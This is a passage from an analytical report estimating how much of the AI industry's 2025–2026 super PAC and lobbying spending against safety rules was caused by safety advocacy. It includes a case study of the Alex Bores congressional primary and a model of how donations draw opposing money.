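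The lobbying ranges are less precise. They are based on the subjects listed in the filings and are wider where the entries are vague or where a company's known positions suggest more effort than those subjects do. Meta's lower bound is close to one bill in 40, and its upper bound allows for lobbying on preemption that could be reported under a general entry. Only the rows marked "against" or "mostly against" belong in an opposition total.

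| Spender | Direction on safety rules | Safety share | Main reason for the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future's super PACs | Against | 40–85% | Attacked Bores, but also supported data centres and general allies |
| Build American AI | Mostly against | 50–90% | Campaigns for preemption, which would also override unrelated state laws |
| Meta's state election committees | Mostly against | 10–50% | Little evidence of which state rules matter most to Meta |
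| OpenAI's federal lobbying | Mostly against | 10–50% | Opposed SB 1047, but its federal reports are very vague |
| Meta's federal lobbying | Mostly against | 2–15% | Mostly child safety, privacy and trade |
| Google's and Microsoft's federal lobbying | Mostly against | 2–15% | Broad commercial agendas, with some interest in preemption |
| Nvidia's federal lobbying | Unclear | 0–5% | Chip exports, which would raise the share above half if they counted as safety |
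| Anthropic's federal lobbying | Mostly for | 10–50% | Supports testing and oversight, but lobbies on much else |
| Public First network | For | 60–90% | Also campaigns on children, jobs and export controls |

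## How much of the opposition spending safety advocacy caused

Safety advocacy may have caused only a fraction of the $15 million to $32 million that Leading the Future spent against safety rules, and of the smaller amount that companies spent on federal lobbying against them. That fraction is the counterfactual share. For example, if companies spent $20 million against safety rules and would have spent $14 million without any safety advocacy, advocacy caused the other $6 million, and the share is 30 per cent.

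Nobody can observe the $14 million, and equally credible evidence supports a figure close to zero and a figure close to the whole amount.

### What "without safety advocacy" means

Safety advocacy probably caused only part of the opposition spending. Even without advocates, legislators would probably have written some safety bills in response to accidents or worried constituents. Much of the money supports friendly candidates or preemption, which also serve the companies' other interests. POGO cites a count of at least 99 AI bills in the current Congress, about half of them aimed at "mitigating harms", so the industry would have had plenty to fight even without bills on catastrophic risk.

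Two causes can also both be necessary for the same spending. Suppose OpenAI would have ignored safety bills if it had stayed small, and would have stayed out of elections if nobody had proposed any rules. Removing either its growth or the advocacy would then remove all of its election spending, so proof that growth mattered doesn't rule out advocacy as a cause. A donor only needs to estimate what OpenAI would have spent without the advocacy, because a donor can withhold a grant but can't stop OpenAI from growing.

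Leicht expects that building systems smarter than people will make AI safety a mainstream concern whatever advocates do. If the industry would have organised by 2028 anyway, advocacy brought its spending forward by a few years. Advocacy could then account for a large share of the 2026 spending even though its lasting effect was small.

### Evidence that advocacy provoked the spending

Leading the Future launched less than two months after the Senate removed the moratorium on state AI laws. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI had both supported the moratorium (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon*). The defeat gave both companies an obvious reason to try to change who sits in Congress. The network chose to operate first in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio. New York's legislature had just passed the RAISE Act, and California's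 was about to pass SB 53.

The network's stated aims also suggest that it was responding to safety advocates. One aim was to counter "doomer" voices who want to regulate AI before it becomes too powerful, according to SiliconANGLE's *Silicon Valley AI leaders launch $100M Leading the Future super-PAC* (2025). That description fits safety advocates much better than musicians, trade unions or parents' groups. The network's leaders, Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, later accused Alex Bores of pushing "ideological and politically motivated legislation", Transformer reports.

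David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI and crypto, blamed the funders of safety work for public distrust of AI. *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that in November 2025 Sacks said a $1 billion "Doomer Industrial Complex" had manufactured this distrust. The $1 billion figure came from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who maps the organisations and donors concerned with existential risk. Weiss-Blatt identified Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker backed by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, as by far the largest donor. Open Philanthropy replied that it supports nonpartisan work to manage AI's risks and that leaders across the political spectrum share its concern.

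If Sacks were right that most of the public demand for regulation traces back to a few donors, safety advocacy would have caused a very large share of the opposition spending. The evidence offered was a poll in which 83 per cent of respondents in China, and only 39 per cent in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries differ in many other ways, so the poll does not show that donors caused the gap. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and job loss, which are not the risks that the wealthy donors talk about. The $1 billion includes money for research as well as political advocacy.

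Stated motives are weak evidence of how much of the spending safety advocacy caused. A group that needs donations benefits from naming an enemy, and "doomers" are a more convenient enemy than parents worried about chatbots. The network's launch statement also promised to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority", an objection it could raise to almost any regulation. According to an article republished by the Office of Rep. Lieu, both super PAC networks support some guardrails and agree on parts of child safety.

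The moratorium's defeat is better evidence because it is an event rather than a slogan, but safety advocates were only part of the coalition that defeated it. Leicht calls the coalition "almost impossibly broad" and says it included child safety groups, labour unions and populists. Senators often join the winning side late, so a vote can end 99 to 1 even if the fight was close, but the moratorium might well have failed without the safety groups. In that case, its defeat could have caused the launch even though safety advocacy caused neither.

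Leicht also argues that when a few closely connected organisations spend most of the safety money, opponents can point to them and raise money against them. This may explain some later spending, but Leading the Future can't have launched in reaction to rival election money, because its rival, Public First, appeared months later. Any provocation must have come from earlier lobbying and legislation.

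Some safety advocates attribute the spending to public opinion instead. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that AI companies are spending so much because "the American people are demanding accountability, transparency, and regulation". If this is right, advocates are responsible for the spending only to the extent that they changed voters' opinions.

### Fairshake, a campaign without a safety movement

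The cryptocurrency industry can serve as a comparison because it faced regulation but had no equivalent of the AI safety movement. FTX, a large crypto exchange, collapsed in a fraud scandal in November 2022, and federal regulators became more aggressive. In June 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission sued Coinbase, the largest American exchange, for operating without the registration required by securities law. Losing could have ended much of Coinbase's business. Coinbase became one of the main donors to the super PAC Fairshake, along with Andreessen Horowitz and Ripple, another crypto company the commission had sued.

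The crypto super PAC Fairshake and its affiliates spent roughly $130 million on the 2024 elections. They spent about $10 million opposing Katie Porter in California, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez, and around $40 million on the Senate race in Ohio, where the crypto sceptic Sherrod Brown lost. SiliconANGLE notes that candidates Fairshake supported later helped pass crypto-friendly legislation. Even with these allies in office, crypto groups spent $170 million on the 2026 midterms by White's count, more than four times Leading the Future's independent expenditures.

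Crypto had critics, including senators and consumer groups, but no network of philanthropists comparable to the one that funds AI safety. Fairshake therefore shows that a rich industry threatened by regulators can build a very large super PAC even without such a network opposing it. The Campaign Legal Center also compares AI with the oil and drug industries. Oil is a poorer comparison here because environmental groups have campaigned against oil companies for decades, so nobody knows what those companies would have spent without that opposition.

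Leading the Future inherited much of Fairshake's organisation. Vlasto worked for both, and Andreessen Horowitz funded both. Transformer found that Jill Barclay, the legal president of Build American AI, had been treasurer of a group that funded attacks on politicians seen as sceptical of crypto. The donors, the consultants and a method that appeared to work were already in place, so reusing them for AI would not have required much provocation.

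The comparison with crypto is imperfect because regulators were suing Coinbase over its core business, while AI companies in August 2025 had a friendly president who had already revoked the federal reporting rules. The main threat to AI companies came from the states, and safety advocates had contributed to it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, for example, co-sponsored SB 1047. Without such groups, the AI industry would have faced less danger than crypto did and might have built a smaller super PAC network or waited for another election.

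Andreessen Horowitz's history also fits both explanations. In December 2023, the firm's co-founder Ben Horowitz announced in a post, *Politics and the Future*, that it would start supporting candidates who favoured technology and opposing those who did not. SB 1047, the first big state safety bill, did not exist yet, so it can't have prompted the decision. But safety advocacy was already prominent and had plainly annoyed the firm's founders. In October, Marc Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* had listed "existential risk" among the ideas it blamed for demoralising society, and President Biden had signed Executive Order 14110 six weeks before Horowitz's post.

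### Growth as a rival explanation

AI companies had much more to protect in 2026 than in 2023. The Campaign Legal Center puts the American AI market's revenue at about $41 billion in 2025 and reports that by some measures it had passed $100 billion in 2026. An industry of that size would normally hire lobbyists even if nobody had mentioned catastrophic risk.

Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion a year later (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). The table compares this with its federal lobbying.

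| Quarter | Revenue | Federal lobbying | Lobbying per $1,000 of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | $1.4 billion | $1.0 million | 71 cents |
| Q1 2026 | about $4.8 billion | $1.56 million | 33 cents |
| Q2 2026 | $11.6 billion | $1.97 million | 17 cents |
| Q3 2026 | $17.0 billion | about $2.4–2.8 million (estimate) | 14–16 cents |

The revenue for the first quarter of 2026 is calculated from the 144 per cent growth that Nolan reports for the second quarter. The last lobbying figure is based on the assumption that Anthropic kept its second-quarter share of the combined spending by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, after a correction for double-counted fees.

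Anthropic's lobbying grew much more slowly than its revenue, rising about 25 per cent for each doubling of revenue from the third quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026. If its lobbying had grown as fast as its revenue, Anthropic would have spent about $12 million in the third quarter of 2026, well above the $7.5 million that POGO reports for all three companies together. Revenue growth is therefore more than large enough to account for the increase in lobbying, although that doesn't prove it was the cause. Companies rarely lobby in strict proportion to their sales, and a new lobbying office can grow quickly from almost nothing.

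Anthropic supports binding safety rules, yet its lobbying spending grew faster than OpenAI's. Food & Water Watch's *AI Giants Anthropic and Open AI Supercharged Lobbying Spending Under Trump* (2026) compares the five quarters after President Trump took office with the five before. Anthropic's spending rose by 494 per cent and OpenAI's by 98.5 per cent. Since a supporter of safety rules increased its lobbying this much, a doubling of an opponent's spending is not by itself evidence of backlash.

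The timing also fits poorly with a backlash explanation. The earlier five quarters include the last fifteen months of the Biden administration, when the federal reporting rules were in force. OpenAI spent twice as much after President Trump revoked them. It wasn't responding to a growing threat of federal safety rules, but it may have wanted Congress to override the state laws, which would make some of the increase a response to safety advocacy.

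Growth explains the super PAC money less well. It raised how much the donors stood to lose, but Andreessen and Horowitz could have afforded their donations years earlier, so their ability to pay doesn't explain when they gave.

### Other reasons to spend more

Lobbying increased during several disputes unrelated to safety bills. Anthropic's lobbying report for the first quarter of 2026 lists Pentagon procurement, "Supply Chain Risk" and its acceptable use policy, the subjects of its dispute with the Defense Department over how the military could use its models. Fortune (2026) describes the company's relations with the White House in this period as rocky, and the Washington Examiner connects the increase in Anthropic's lobbying to its clashes with the administration.

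OpenAI and Anthropic were also preparing to sell shares to the public. The Next Web describes their record lobbying in the second quarter of 2026 as an attempt to gain influence before the midterms and their stock-market debuts. A company preparing to list its shares has good reason to settle disputes with the government, because investors will account for them in the share price. Anthropic's filing disclosed about $895 billion in spending commitments, Nolan reports, most of it for computing and infrastructure. Commitments that large give a company a large interest in energy policy and permits for data centres.

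Data centre permits were becoming harder to get. A Gallup poll cited by the Campaign Legal Center found that 70 per cent of Americans opposed AI data centres in their area, mostly over the environment and quality of life. Safety advocates did not create that hostility, though some may have benefited from it. The Federal Trade Commission gave AI companies another reason to hire lobbyists when it sent them subpoenas in the autumn of 2026. Nvidia also had chip sales to protect, and won approval to sell AI chips to China, Bloomberg Government reports.

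Larger companies also had other reasons to lobby. Issue One links technology companies' lobbying in early 2026 to major losses in court. Andreessen Horowitz's federal lobbying reached a record in the quarter when Leading the Future launched, but Axios lists digital assets, tax and financial technology among the subjects, along with AI.

The election calendar explains much of the super PACs' timing. A group that wanted to influence the 2026 primaries had to raise money in 2025, just as Fairshake raised money in 2023 for the 2024 elections. Leading the Future would have had reason to launch in August 2025 even if the Senate had passed the moratorium. The vote may have helped bring in donors, but the calendar makes the launch date weaker evidence that the vote prompted the launch.

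### Why companies keep lobbying once they start

One provocation may have a long effect, because companies that start lobbying tend to continue. *The Dynamics of Firm Lobbying* (Kerr, Lincoln and Mishra, 2014) found that most of the publicly traded American companies it studied never lobbied, but more than nine in ten of those that lobbied in one year did so again the next. The paper attributes much of this persistence to the cost of starting, since a company has to hire people, learn the process and build relationships before it can achieve much.

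One study looked at a cut in the number of H-1B visas, which allow companies to employ skilled foreign workers. Companies that already lobbied on other subjects took up immigration, while companies without lobbyists mostly stayed out, even though many of them also needed the visas. Meta's flat lobbying total fits this pattern, since the company may have shifted spending towards AI bills.

For OpenAI and Anthropic, when they started lobbying matters more. OpenAI's own federal reports begin in the last quarter of 2023, when President Biden signed the executive order, and Anthropic registered a month after SB 1047 was introduced. If the early debate over safety persuaded OpenAI to open a Washington office sooner, some of its spending in 2026 is a delayed effect of advocacy in 2023. But OpenAI was growing so fast that it would surely have opened one soon anyway, so advocacy probably added months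 of lobbying, not years.

*Ex Post Lobbying* (You, 2017) found that much of the lobbying on enacted federal bills takes place after Congress passes them, because companies still want to influence how agencies apply the law. AI companies can likewise lobby over how SB 53 and the RAISE Act are applied, and can press Congress to override both. An analyst who expects opposition to fall after a law passes, and treats any remaining spending as ordinary business, will underestimate the counterfactual share.

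### Three ways to measure the effect

An event study would compare spending just before and just after a bill's introduction, passage or defeat. To work well, it needs many events whose dates the companies did not expect, frequent data, and spending sorted by subject. Quarterly lobbying totals are too coarse for this, and there have been only about half a dozen major events since 2023. The moratorium vote, SB 53 and the RAISE Act all fell within six months of one another.

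There are so few quarters of lobbying data that an analyst could use them to argue either that companies reacted to safety advocacy or that they did not. In the quarter after the moratorium's defeat, OpenAI's lobbying spending rose 48 per cent, from $620,000 to $920,000. But the chipmaker AMD, which was lobbying on chip security and subsidies, also raised its spending by 36 per cent, from $1.1 million to $1.5 million, Axios reports. Nvidia's spending tripled. In the following quarter, OpenAI's spending slipped to $890,000 and Nvidia's also fell, according to Axios, even though President Trump signed his order against state AI laws and New York enacted the RAISE Act in those months. A six-week federal government shutdown may have held lobbying down.

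Part of the reaction to a vote comes before it, because companies lobby to change the result. This makes the vote's effect on spending harder to measure. Leading the Future's founders probably needed longer than eight weeks to find their donors and staff. If they began before the Senate vote, a simple before-and-after comparison would make the vote look like the cause of a decision they had already made.

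Another design compares AI-only companies with other technology companies. It needs a comparison group that is growing at a similar rate and facing similar politics but would not be hurt by safety rules. No such group exists, because Meta, Google and Microsoft all develop advanced models and the rules affect them too. The companies also share lobbyists. Issue One found 31 people at outside firms who each represented two or more of the six technology and AI companies it tracked in the second quarter of 2026.

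Estimates of backlash based on comparing OpenAI's lobbying with another company's are not very reliable, because the choice of company can reverse the result. OpenAI's lobbying rose from $560,000 in the first quarter of 2025 to $1.02 million a year later, while Alphabet's rose by about 11 per cent, according to figures in Fortune. At Alphabet's growth rate, OpenAI would have spent about $620,000, so the other $400,000 would be attributed to backlash. At Anthropic's rate, it would have spent about $2.4 million, which is $1.4 million more than it did, so the estimated backlash is negative. Anthropic is closer to OpenAI in age and business, but its fights with the administration make it unusual.

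A comparison between states would test whether the AI industry's political spending rose more in states with safety bills than in states without them. It requires similar disclosure rules across states, a record of each lobbying client's position, and bills that were introduced for reasons unrelated to the industry's presence. The last condition is far from met. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, represented San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic are both based. California would have attracted more AI lobbying than most states even without the bill.

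Spending also crosses state lines. A company may fight a bill in New York because it fears that Illinois will copy it, and a federal super PAC can punish a state legislator who runs for Congress. Safety bills can therefore affect spending in states that have none. Ohio was one of Leading the Future's first four states, yet it is much better known for Fairshake's campaign against Sherrod Brown than for AI safety legislation. The choice of Ohio fits a national election strategy at least as well as it fits a response to state bills.

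### A range for the counterfactual share

None of these designs produces a usable estimate, so any number rests on judgement. The evidence differs enough between kinds of spending that the table gives separate ranges instead of a single guess. The ranges apply only to money already classed as opposition to safety rules.

| Opposition spending | Counterfactual share (judgement) | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
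| Leading the Future's campaign against Bores, about $8 million | 70–95% | The network chose its target over AI safety legislation |
| Leading the Future's other spending against safety rules, $7–24 million | 10–40% | Fairshake's example, and allies who are useful on every AI issue |
| Federal lobbying against safety rules | 10–40% | Rapid growth and many other disputes |

The range for the Bores campaign stays below 100 per cent because a legislator might have championed a similar bill without organised advocacy. For the network's other election spending, the lower figure of 10 per cent would mean that Andreessen Horowitz and its allies would have built almost the same network for AI without safety advocacy. The upper figure of 40 per cent allows that some donors may have joined only because state safety bills alarmed them, and that the budget might have been smaller if the states had seemed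 less threatening.

Safety advocacy caused an estimated 25 to 70 per cent of Leading the Future's total spending against safety rules. The low end combines the lowest shares with the larger estimate of that spending, giving $8 million caused by advocacy out of $32 million. The high end combines the highest shares with the smaller estimate, giving about $10.4 million out of $15 million. Including federal lobbying lowers both ends slightly, so an analyst who needs one range for all of this spending could use 20 to 65 per cent.

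This range covers the effect of all safety advocacy since 2023, not the effect of one more grant. That effect could be much smaller now that the industry has organised, or larger if the grant pays for something new and threatening. Better evidence about when Leading the Future's donors first agreed to fund it would narrow the range most. The lower half would be more plausible if Andreessen Horowitz committed its money before the fight over the moratorium, and the upper half if Brockman and the other donors joined only after the Senate vote and gave state safety bills as their reason in private as well as in public.

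## The Alex Bores race as a test of whether money draws opposing money

Before Leading the Future spent anything against Alex Bores, Eric Neyman published an estimate of how much opposing money a donation to Bores would attract. The Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district therefore lets us compare his forecast with the spending that followed. The race gives good evidence that championing a safety law can attract opposition, but much weaker evidence that donating to the champion attracts more.

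### Neyman's model

Neyman wanted to know how much money would raise Bores's chance of winning by one percentage point. The model covers only the primary, because the district is so Democratic that its winner was almost certain to take the seat. It assumes that extra money changes the result only if Bores would otherwise lose narrowly.

| Input | Neyman's value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one extra vote | $300 | A typical $100, tripled for an expensive, well-funded race |
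| Turnout | 90,000 | Recent primaries in the district |
| Margin between the top two | 0 to 30 points, all equally likely | Hard to predict so early |
| Chance that Bores is in the top two | 2 in 3 | Three main candidates at the time |
| Chance that he is behind, if so | 1 in 2 | Even odds in a close race |
| Early-money multiplier | 2, or 2.5 on launch day | Early money attracts endorsements |
| Discount for extra opposing money | 10% | A super PAC might respond |

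If every margin from 0 to 30 points is equally likely, the chance of a margin under one point is 1 in 30. Multiplying that by 2/3 and by 1/2 gives a 1 in 90 (1.1 per cent) chance that Bores loses by less than a point. Neyman preferred a simulation of all the candidates' vote shares, which gave 1.45 per cent. With 90,000 voters, 1,000 votes is slightly more than one point, so Neyman put the chance of losing by fewer than 1,000 votes at about 1.6 per cent.

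At $300 each, 1,000 votes cost $300,000. That sum would raise Bores's chance of winning by 1.6 percentage points, so one point costs about $190,000. The early-money multiplier cuts this to $75,000 on launch day, 20 October 2025, and to $95,000 for the rest of the year. The discount for opposing money raises these figures to about $85,000 and $105,000.

Neyman calculated the 10 per cent discount from several guesses. Neyman guessed that a technology super PAC had an 80 per cent chance of entering the race even if Bores raised very little, and that if it entered, an extra $1 million for Bores on launch day would lead it to spend another $300,000. Neyman also guessed that the extra $1 million would make the super PAC five percentage points more likely to enter, and that it would spend about $2 million if it did.

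Together these guesses imply that each extra $1 million raised for Bores draws an extra $340,000 in opposing money, a response ratio of 0.34. Neyman assumed that a super PAC's dollar was only a quarter as effective as a dollar donated early, so the opposing money would offset $85,000 of each $1 million, or 8.5 per cent. After weighing some smaller considerations, Neyman rounded this to 10 per cent.

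### Dickens's check

Michael Dickens rebuilt the model in November 2025 for *Epistemic spot check*, replacing most of the single values with ranges. Dickens agreed with the model's structure but found the answer much less certain. The middle half of the results ran from $36,000 to $380,000 per percentage point, compared with an equivalent range of about $49,000 to $210,000 that Dickens inferred for Neyman.

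The cost per vote mattered most. In a 15-minute search, Dickens found one study that estimated $145 per vote in elections from 1990 to 2000, and a randomised trial of campaign mail that implied an implausibly low cost. Neyman's figure of $300 still seemed reasonable to Dickens, but with an upper quartile ten times the lower.

Dickens called the next two most important inputs, the early-money multiplier and the discount for opposing money, "completely made up". Money for Bores seemed quite likely to attract money against him, so Dickens thought a 10 per cent discount was too low, but kept the range centred there.

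Dickens did not expect a much larger discount, partly because of a mistaken belief that super PACs could not advertise directly for or against a candidate, which would make their money less useful than a campaign's own. Super PACs can run such ads, and Leading the Future did so throughout this race. Correcting the mistake strengthens the case for a discount above 10 per cent.

### How the spending grew

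Leading the Future announced in November 2025 that it would try to keep Bores out of Congress. Politico's *Silicon Valley's anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor* reports that the group described this as payback for his work on a state AI safety bill. Leading the Future's rival, Public First, entered the race three months later. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* reported on 19 February 2026 that Public First's Democratic arm was spending $450,000 to support Bores, after $1.1 million of attacks on him.

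The table shows how the totals grew. The February figure for spending against Bores comes from the *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026) filed by Think Big, the Leading the Future affiliate that ran the attacks. The March figures come from Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race*, and the early June figures from Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*. The 17 June totals come from Fortune (2026), and the final totals from AInauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores*.

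| Date in 2026 | Against Bores | For Bores |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-February | $1.2 million | at least $0.45 million |
| Early March | $1.95 million | $0.6 million |
| Early June | $4.2 million | $5.5 million |
| 17 June | over $7 million | over $10 million |
| After the vote on 23 June | $8.15 million | $19.26 million |

Most of the money for Bores arrived in the last three weeks. On 10 June Think Big reported spending a total of $6.5 million against him, while Jobs and Democracy PAC, Public First's Democratic super PAC, reported $3.9 million for him. Other groups helped make up the difference. The largest was You Can Push Back, a super PAC launched by Chris Larsen, a crypto billionaire and Anthropic investor.

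Bores lost to Micah Lasher, another state legislator, by 35 per cent to 39.1 per cent. At the turnout Neyman had assumed, the gap was about 3,700 votes, far more than the 1,000 within which donations were expected to matter under the model.

### Reconciling the totals

Published counts of the spending against Bores agree on about $8 million. Bores said in an election-night statement that opponents had spent more than $10 million, but the filings do not show that much from Leading the Future. Counts of the spending for Bores vary much more because several groups outside the Public First network also supported him.

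| Both sides together | Groups included | Implied support for Bores |
|---|---|---|
| $21.3 million | The Leading the Future and Public First networks | about $13 million |
| more than $23 million | Groups linked to OpenAI and Anthropic | about $15 million |
| $27.4 million | A wider set of AI super PACs | $19.3 million |
| more than $29 million | All AI and technology groups | about $21 million |

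Sledge gives the smallest total. The second and fourth totals come from WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026), which puts spending by Larsen's super PAC at $3.3 million. That spending accounts for about half the gap between Public First's $13 million and the $19.3 million in AInauten's count. Smaller groups such as Dream NYC and Guardrails Alliance account for some of the rest.

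Repeated filings may also have inflated the larger totals. Citation Needed's *Tech Influence Watch* lists six payments of $294,142 and five of $114,285 by Jobs and Democracy PAC between 15 and 17 June. These could be instalments, or the same purchases reported more than once. If every repeated amount listed for those days is a duplicate, the spending for Bores was about $2.5 million lower than it appears.

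This uncertainty hardly matters for an estimate of opposition, which needs only the $8 million, but it matters more for comparing the two sides. Dividing $8.15 million by $19.26 million gives 42 cents of opposition for each dollar of support. This ratio is close to Neyman's 34 cents but doesn't confirm it, because Neyman's figure is the extra opposition that an extra dollar causes, and much of the $19 million arrived after the attacks had begun, partly in response to them.

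### What drew the attack

Leading the Future named Bores as its main target five months after New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act and three months before Public First entered the race. The attack therefore could not have been a response to Public First's money, but it could have been a response to the bill, as Leading the Future said it was.

Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, also thinks that efforts to pass safety laws provoked the industry, but he holds Anthropic responsible. He argues in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) that Leading the Future was a direct response to the company's growing support for AI legislation. Without that support, he says, "I don't think any of this would have happened necessarily." His group opposed SB 1047, so he has an interest in blaming supporters of such laws, but his account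 matches what Leading the Future said about Bores.

The dates do not completely rule out the possibility that donations influenced Leading the Future's choice of target. Supporters of AI safety began giving to Bores's campaign on 20 October, before the super PAC named him. City & State (2026) found that only 12 per cent of the campaign's money came from donors in the district, and that Berkeley, California, gave more than Manhattan. The campaign's detailed donor list was not yet public in November, but Neyman's appeal was. A candidate with national backing may have looked like a bigger threat.

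Sponsoring a safety law was not enough to attract an attack. Lasher had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act, but WYSU notes that he was not targeted in the same way. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, was also running for Congress, yet Leading the Future spent almost nothing against him. Perhaps it wanted to punish one prominent author of a safety law and chose one who was likely to lose.

The last days of the campaign give some direct evidence about whether money attracts opposing money. From 15 June to the vote on 23 June, Citation Needed lists between $1.5 million and $4 million of spending for Bores, depending on how many of the repeated payments are duplicates. Over the same days it lists a single payment against him, $70,738 for direct mail. Leading the Future had plenty of cash left to answer the surge. But it may have thought the race was already won, or that it was too late for more advertisements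 to help, so early donations could still have drawn a larger response.

None of this gives a better estimate of the discount than 10 per cent. Leading the Future spent about four times the $2 million that Neyman had expected from a super PAC. If its response to donations was also four times as large as Neyman assumed, the discount would be 34 per cent, and a percentage point would have cost about $114,000 on launch day instead of $85,000. But high spending does not imply a large response to donations. If Leading the Future would have spent $8 million regardless of how much Bores raised, the correct discount would be zero.

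### When attacks help their target

The discount also assumes that the opposing money hurts. In an April 2026 update, Neyman argued that Leading the Future's attacks, which had cost about $2.5 million by then, had made Bores more likely to win. They had brought him favourable national coverage of a kind that House candidates rarely get, much of it about why AI billionaires wanted to stop him. Neyman had expected Bores to say little about AI, but after the attacks it arguably became his main issue. Neyman raised his estimate of Bores's chances from 20 per cent to 30 per cent because of many small changes, not just the attacks.

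Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode AI, which supports AI regulation, made a stronger claim after the vote. In Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), he says that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash against it brought Bores within a few thousand votes of winning.

The polls can't show how much of Bores's rise came from the attacks. In March, he led with 20 per cent in Public First's poll, but had 11 per cent in polls by Leading the Future and the campaign of George Conway, a rival candidate. Even if he started at 11 per cent, he gained votes while his supporters were spending more than twice as much as his opponents. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* reports that a super PAC backed by Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, spent $10 million supporting Lasher, Bores's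 main rival.

If Neyman is right about the attacks, opposing money in this race helped Bores, rather than doing a quarter as much harm per dollar as donations did good. The 10 per cent discount should therefore have been a small bonus. The effect could easily be peculiar to a Democratic primary in Manhattan, where being attacked by Silicon Valley billionaires, some of them Trump donors, is useful publicity. A Republican in a rural district might get no such benefit.

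Even if the attacks helped Bores, the contest made each donation less valuable. In October, Neyman expected $3,500 to win about 12 votes, at about $300 each. By April, the estimate had fallen to five votes, at $700 each, because Bores had raised more than Neyman expected and outside groups were spending much more, so voters were already seeing a lot of advertising.

Neyman's estimate for April implies that one percentage point cost up to $350,000, about four times the launch-day figure. Part of the increase was predictable because April donations lacked the extra value of early money. Growth in spending and a slightly more pessimistic view of what campaign money achieves reduced the estimated effectiveness of donations by a factor of 2.5, but the race had stayed close, which increased it by a factor of about 1.5.

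The discount for opposing money left out the crowding from spending on both sides. If a donor's gift provokes an attack, other supporters may also respond with so much money that the next gift achieves little.

### Whether the attack frightened other politicians

Neyman thinks Leading the Future mainly wanted to scare other politicians away from safety legislation, rather than to defeat Bores. Because Bores was an underdog, it could attack him, wait for him to lose and take the credit, whether or not its advertisements had made any difference. Molly White made a similar argument to WYSU, saying that one junior member of Congress would have little effect on AI regulation, but a defeat could serve as a threat to others.

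If this worked, the $8 million would do most of its harm outside New York, by discouraging legislators from introducing bills. The evidence from before the vote is second-hand and comes from Bores's side. Neyman's contacts in Washington said members of Congress were being advised not to take positions in favour of AI safety. Gizmodo describes an op-ed in which Bores claimed that Democratic leaders were telling candidates in competitive races to avoid talking about AI.

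Most assessments after the vote concluded that the super PACs' threat to candidates had weakened. Axios judged that the result was not a sign that future candidates would shy away from AI safety. Lasher supported both the RAISE Act and a moratorium on building data centres, and Rogelberg reports that he promised to pursue the same AI regulation as Bores. On the same day in Utah, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator, won a state senate election after openly criticising AI super PACs. The White House had pressed him to drop an AI transparency bill.

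Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser who was about to join OpenAI, suggested that Leading the Future might have done better to support Bores, according to Politico. He argued that Lasher could prove worse for the industry because of the data centre moratorium. Politico also quoted a person familiar with Leading the Future's strategy as saying that the group was unlikely to run another negative campaign of this kind. Brad Carson of Public First called the loss "a tactical defeat" but a "strategic victory", because it had shown how much money AI safety supporters could raise.

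Carson and Calvin both work for groups that wanted Bores to win, and Kovacevich told Politico that they were trying to make an embarrassing loss look better. He has a point about Public First, which spent $13 million and did not get the prominent champion it wanted in Congress. But a safety group's failure to elect its candidate does not show that Leading the Future frightened anybody. Bores's loss could, however, have made Leading the Future more threatening to politicians if they believed that its attacks had caused the loss.

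The day before the vote, Piper (2026) explained in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* why a method that worked for the crypto industry might fail for AI. Fairshake could punish crypto's critics because most voters were not paying attention to crypto. Americans care about AI and will probably care more, so a politician attacked by the AI industry can gain supporters. But voters still ranked AI well below most other issues in June 2026, and Kovacevich doubted that it was a top priority for them, so the argument may fit later elections better than this one.

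Comparing politicians who were exposed to the threat with those who were not would give better evidence of deterrence. If Leading the Future frightened legislators, those planning to run for Congress should have become less willing to sponsor AI safety bills after November 2025 than colleagues with no such plans. Dated advice from party committees or consultants would also help, especially if it named the super PAC. Advisers who didn't mention it might have told candidates to avoid AI simply because voters cared more about prices.

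Leading the Future's later behaviour makes it less likely that its campaign against Bores had a lasting deterrent effect on legislators. It had other possible targets, such as Manny Rutinel, a Democrat running for Congress in Colorado on a platform of AI regulation, and Carson said that Public First would welcome another fight like the one over Bores. Yet Leading the Future attacked no other Democrat on the same scale, and it later supported Nathaniel Moran, a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act. A legislator looking at that record would have had little reason to expect an attack for sponsoring a safety bill.

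That record was not available in the winter and spring of 2026, when the threat was new and state legislatures were in session. Lasher and Fiefia are easy to find because they kept supporting AI rules. Finding a legislator who dropped a bill that winter would take interviews with the staff and advocates who helped draft it.

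## From dollars spent to an opposition term

To turn disclosed spending into an opposition term, an analyst needs to estimate how much opponents have spent because of safety advocacy and how much of a new grant's benefit their reaction would cancel. The filings help with the first estimate but provide little evidence for the second, which is the one a donor needs.

### Calculating backlash spending

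For each company or group that opposes safety rules:

backlash spending = gross spending × safety share × counterfactual share

The analyst adds up the results for all the opponents and leaves out supporters such as Public First.

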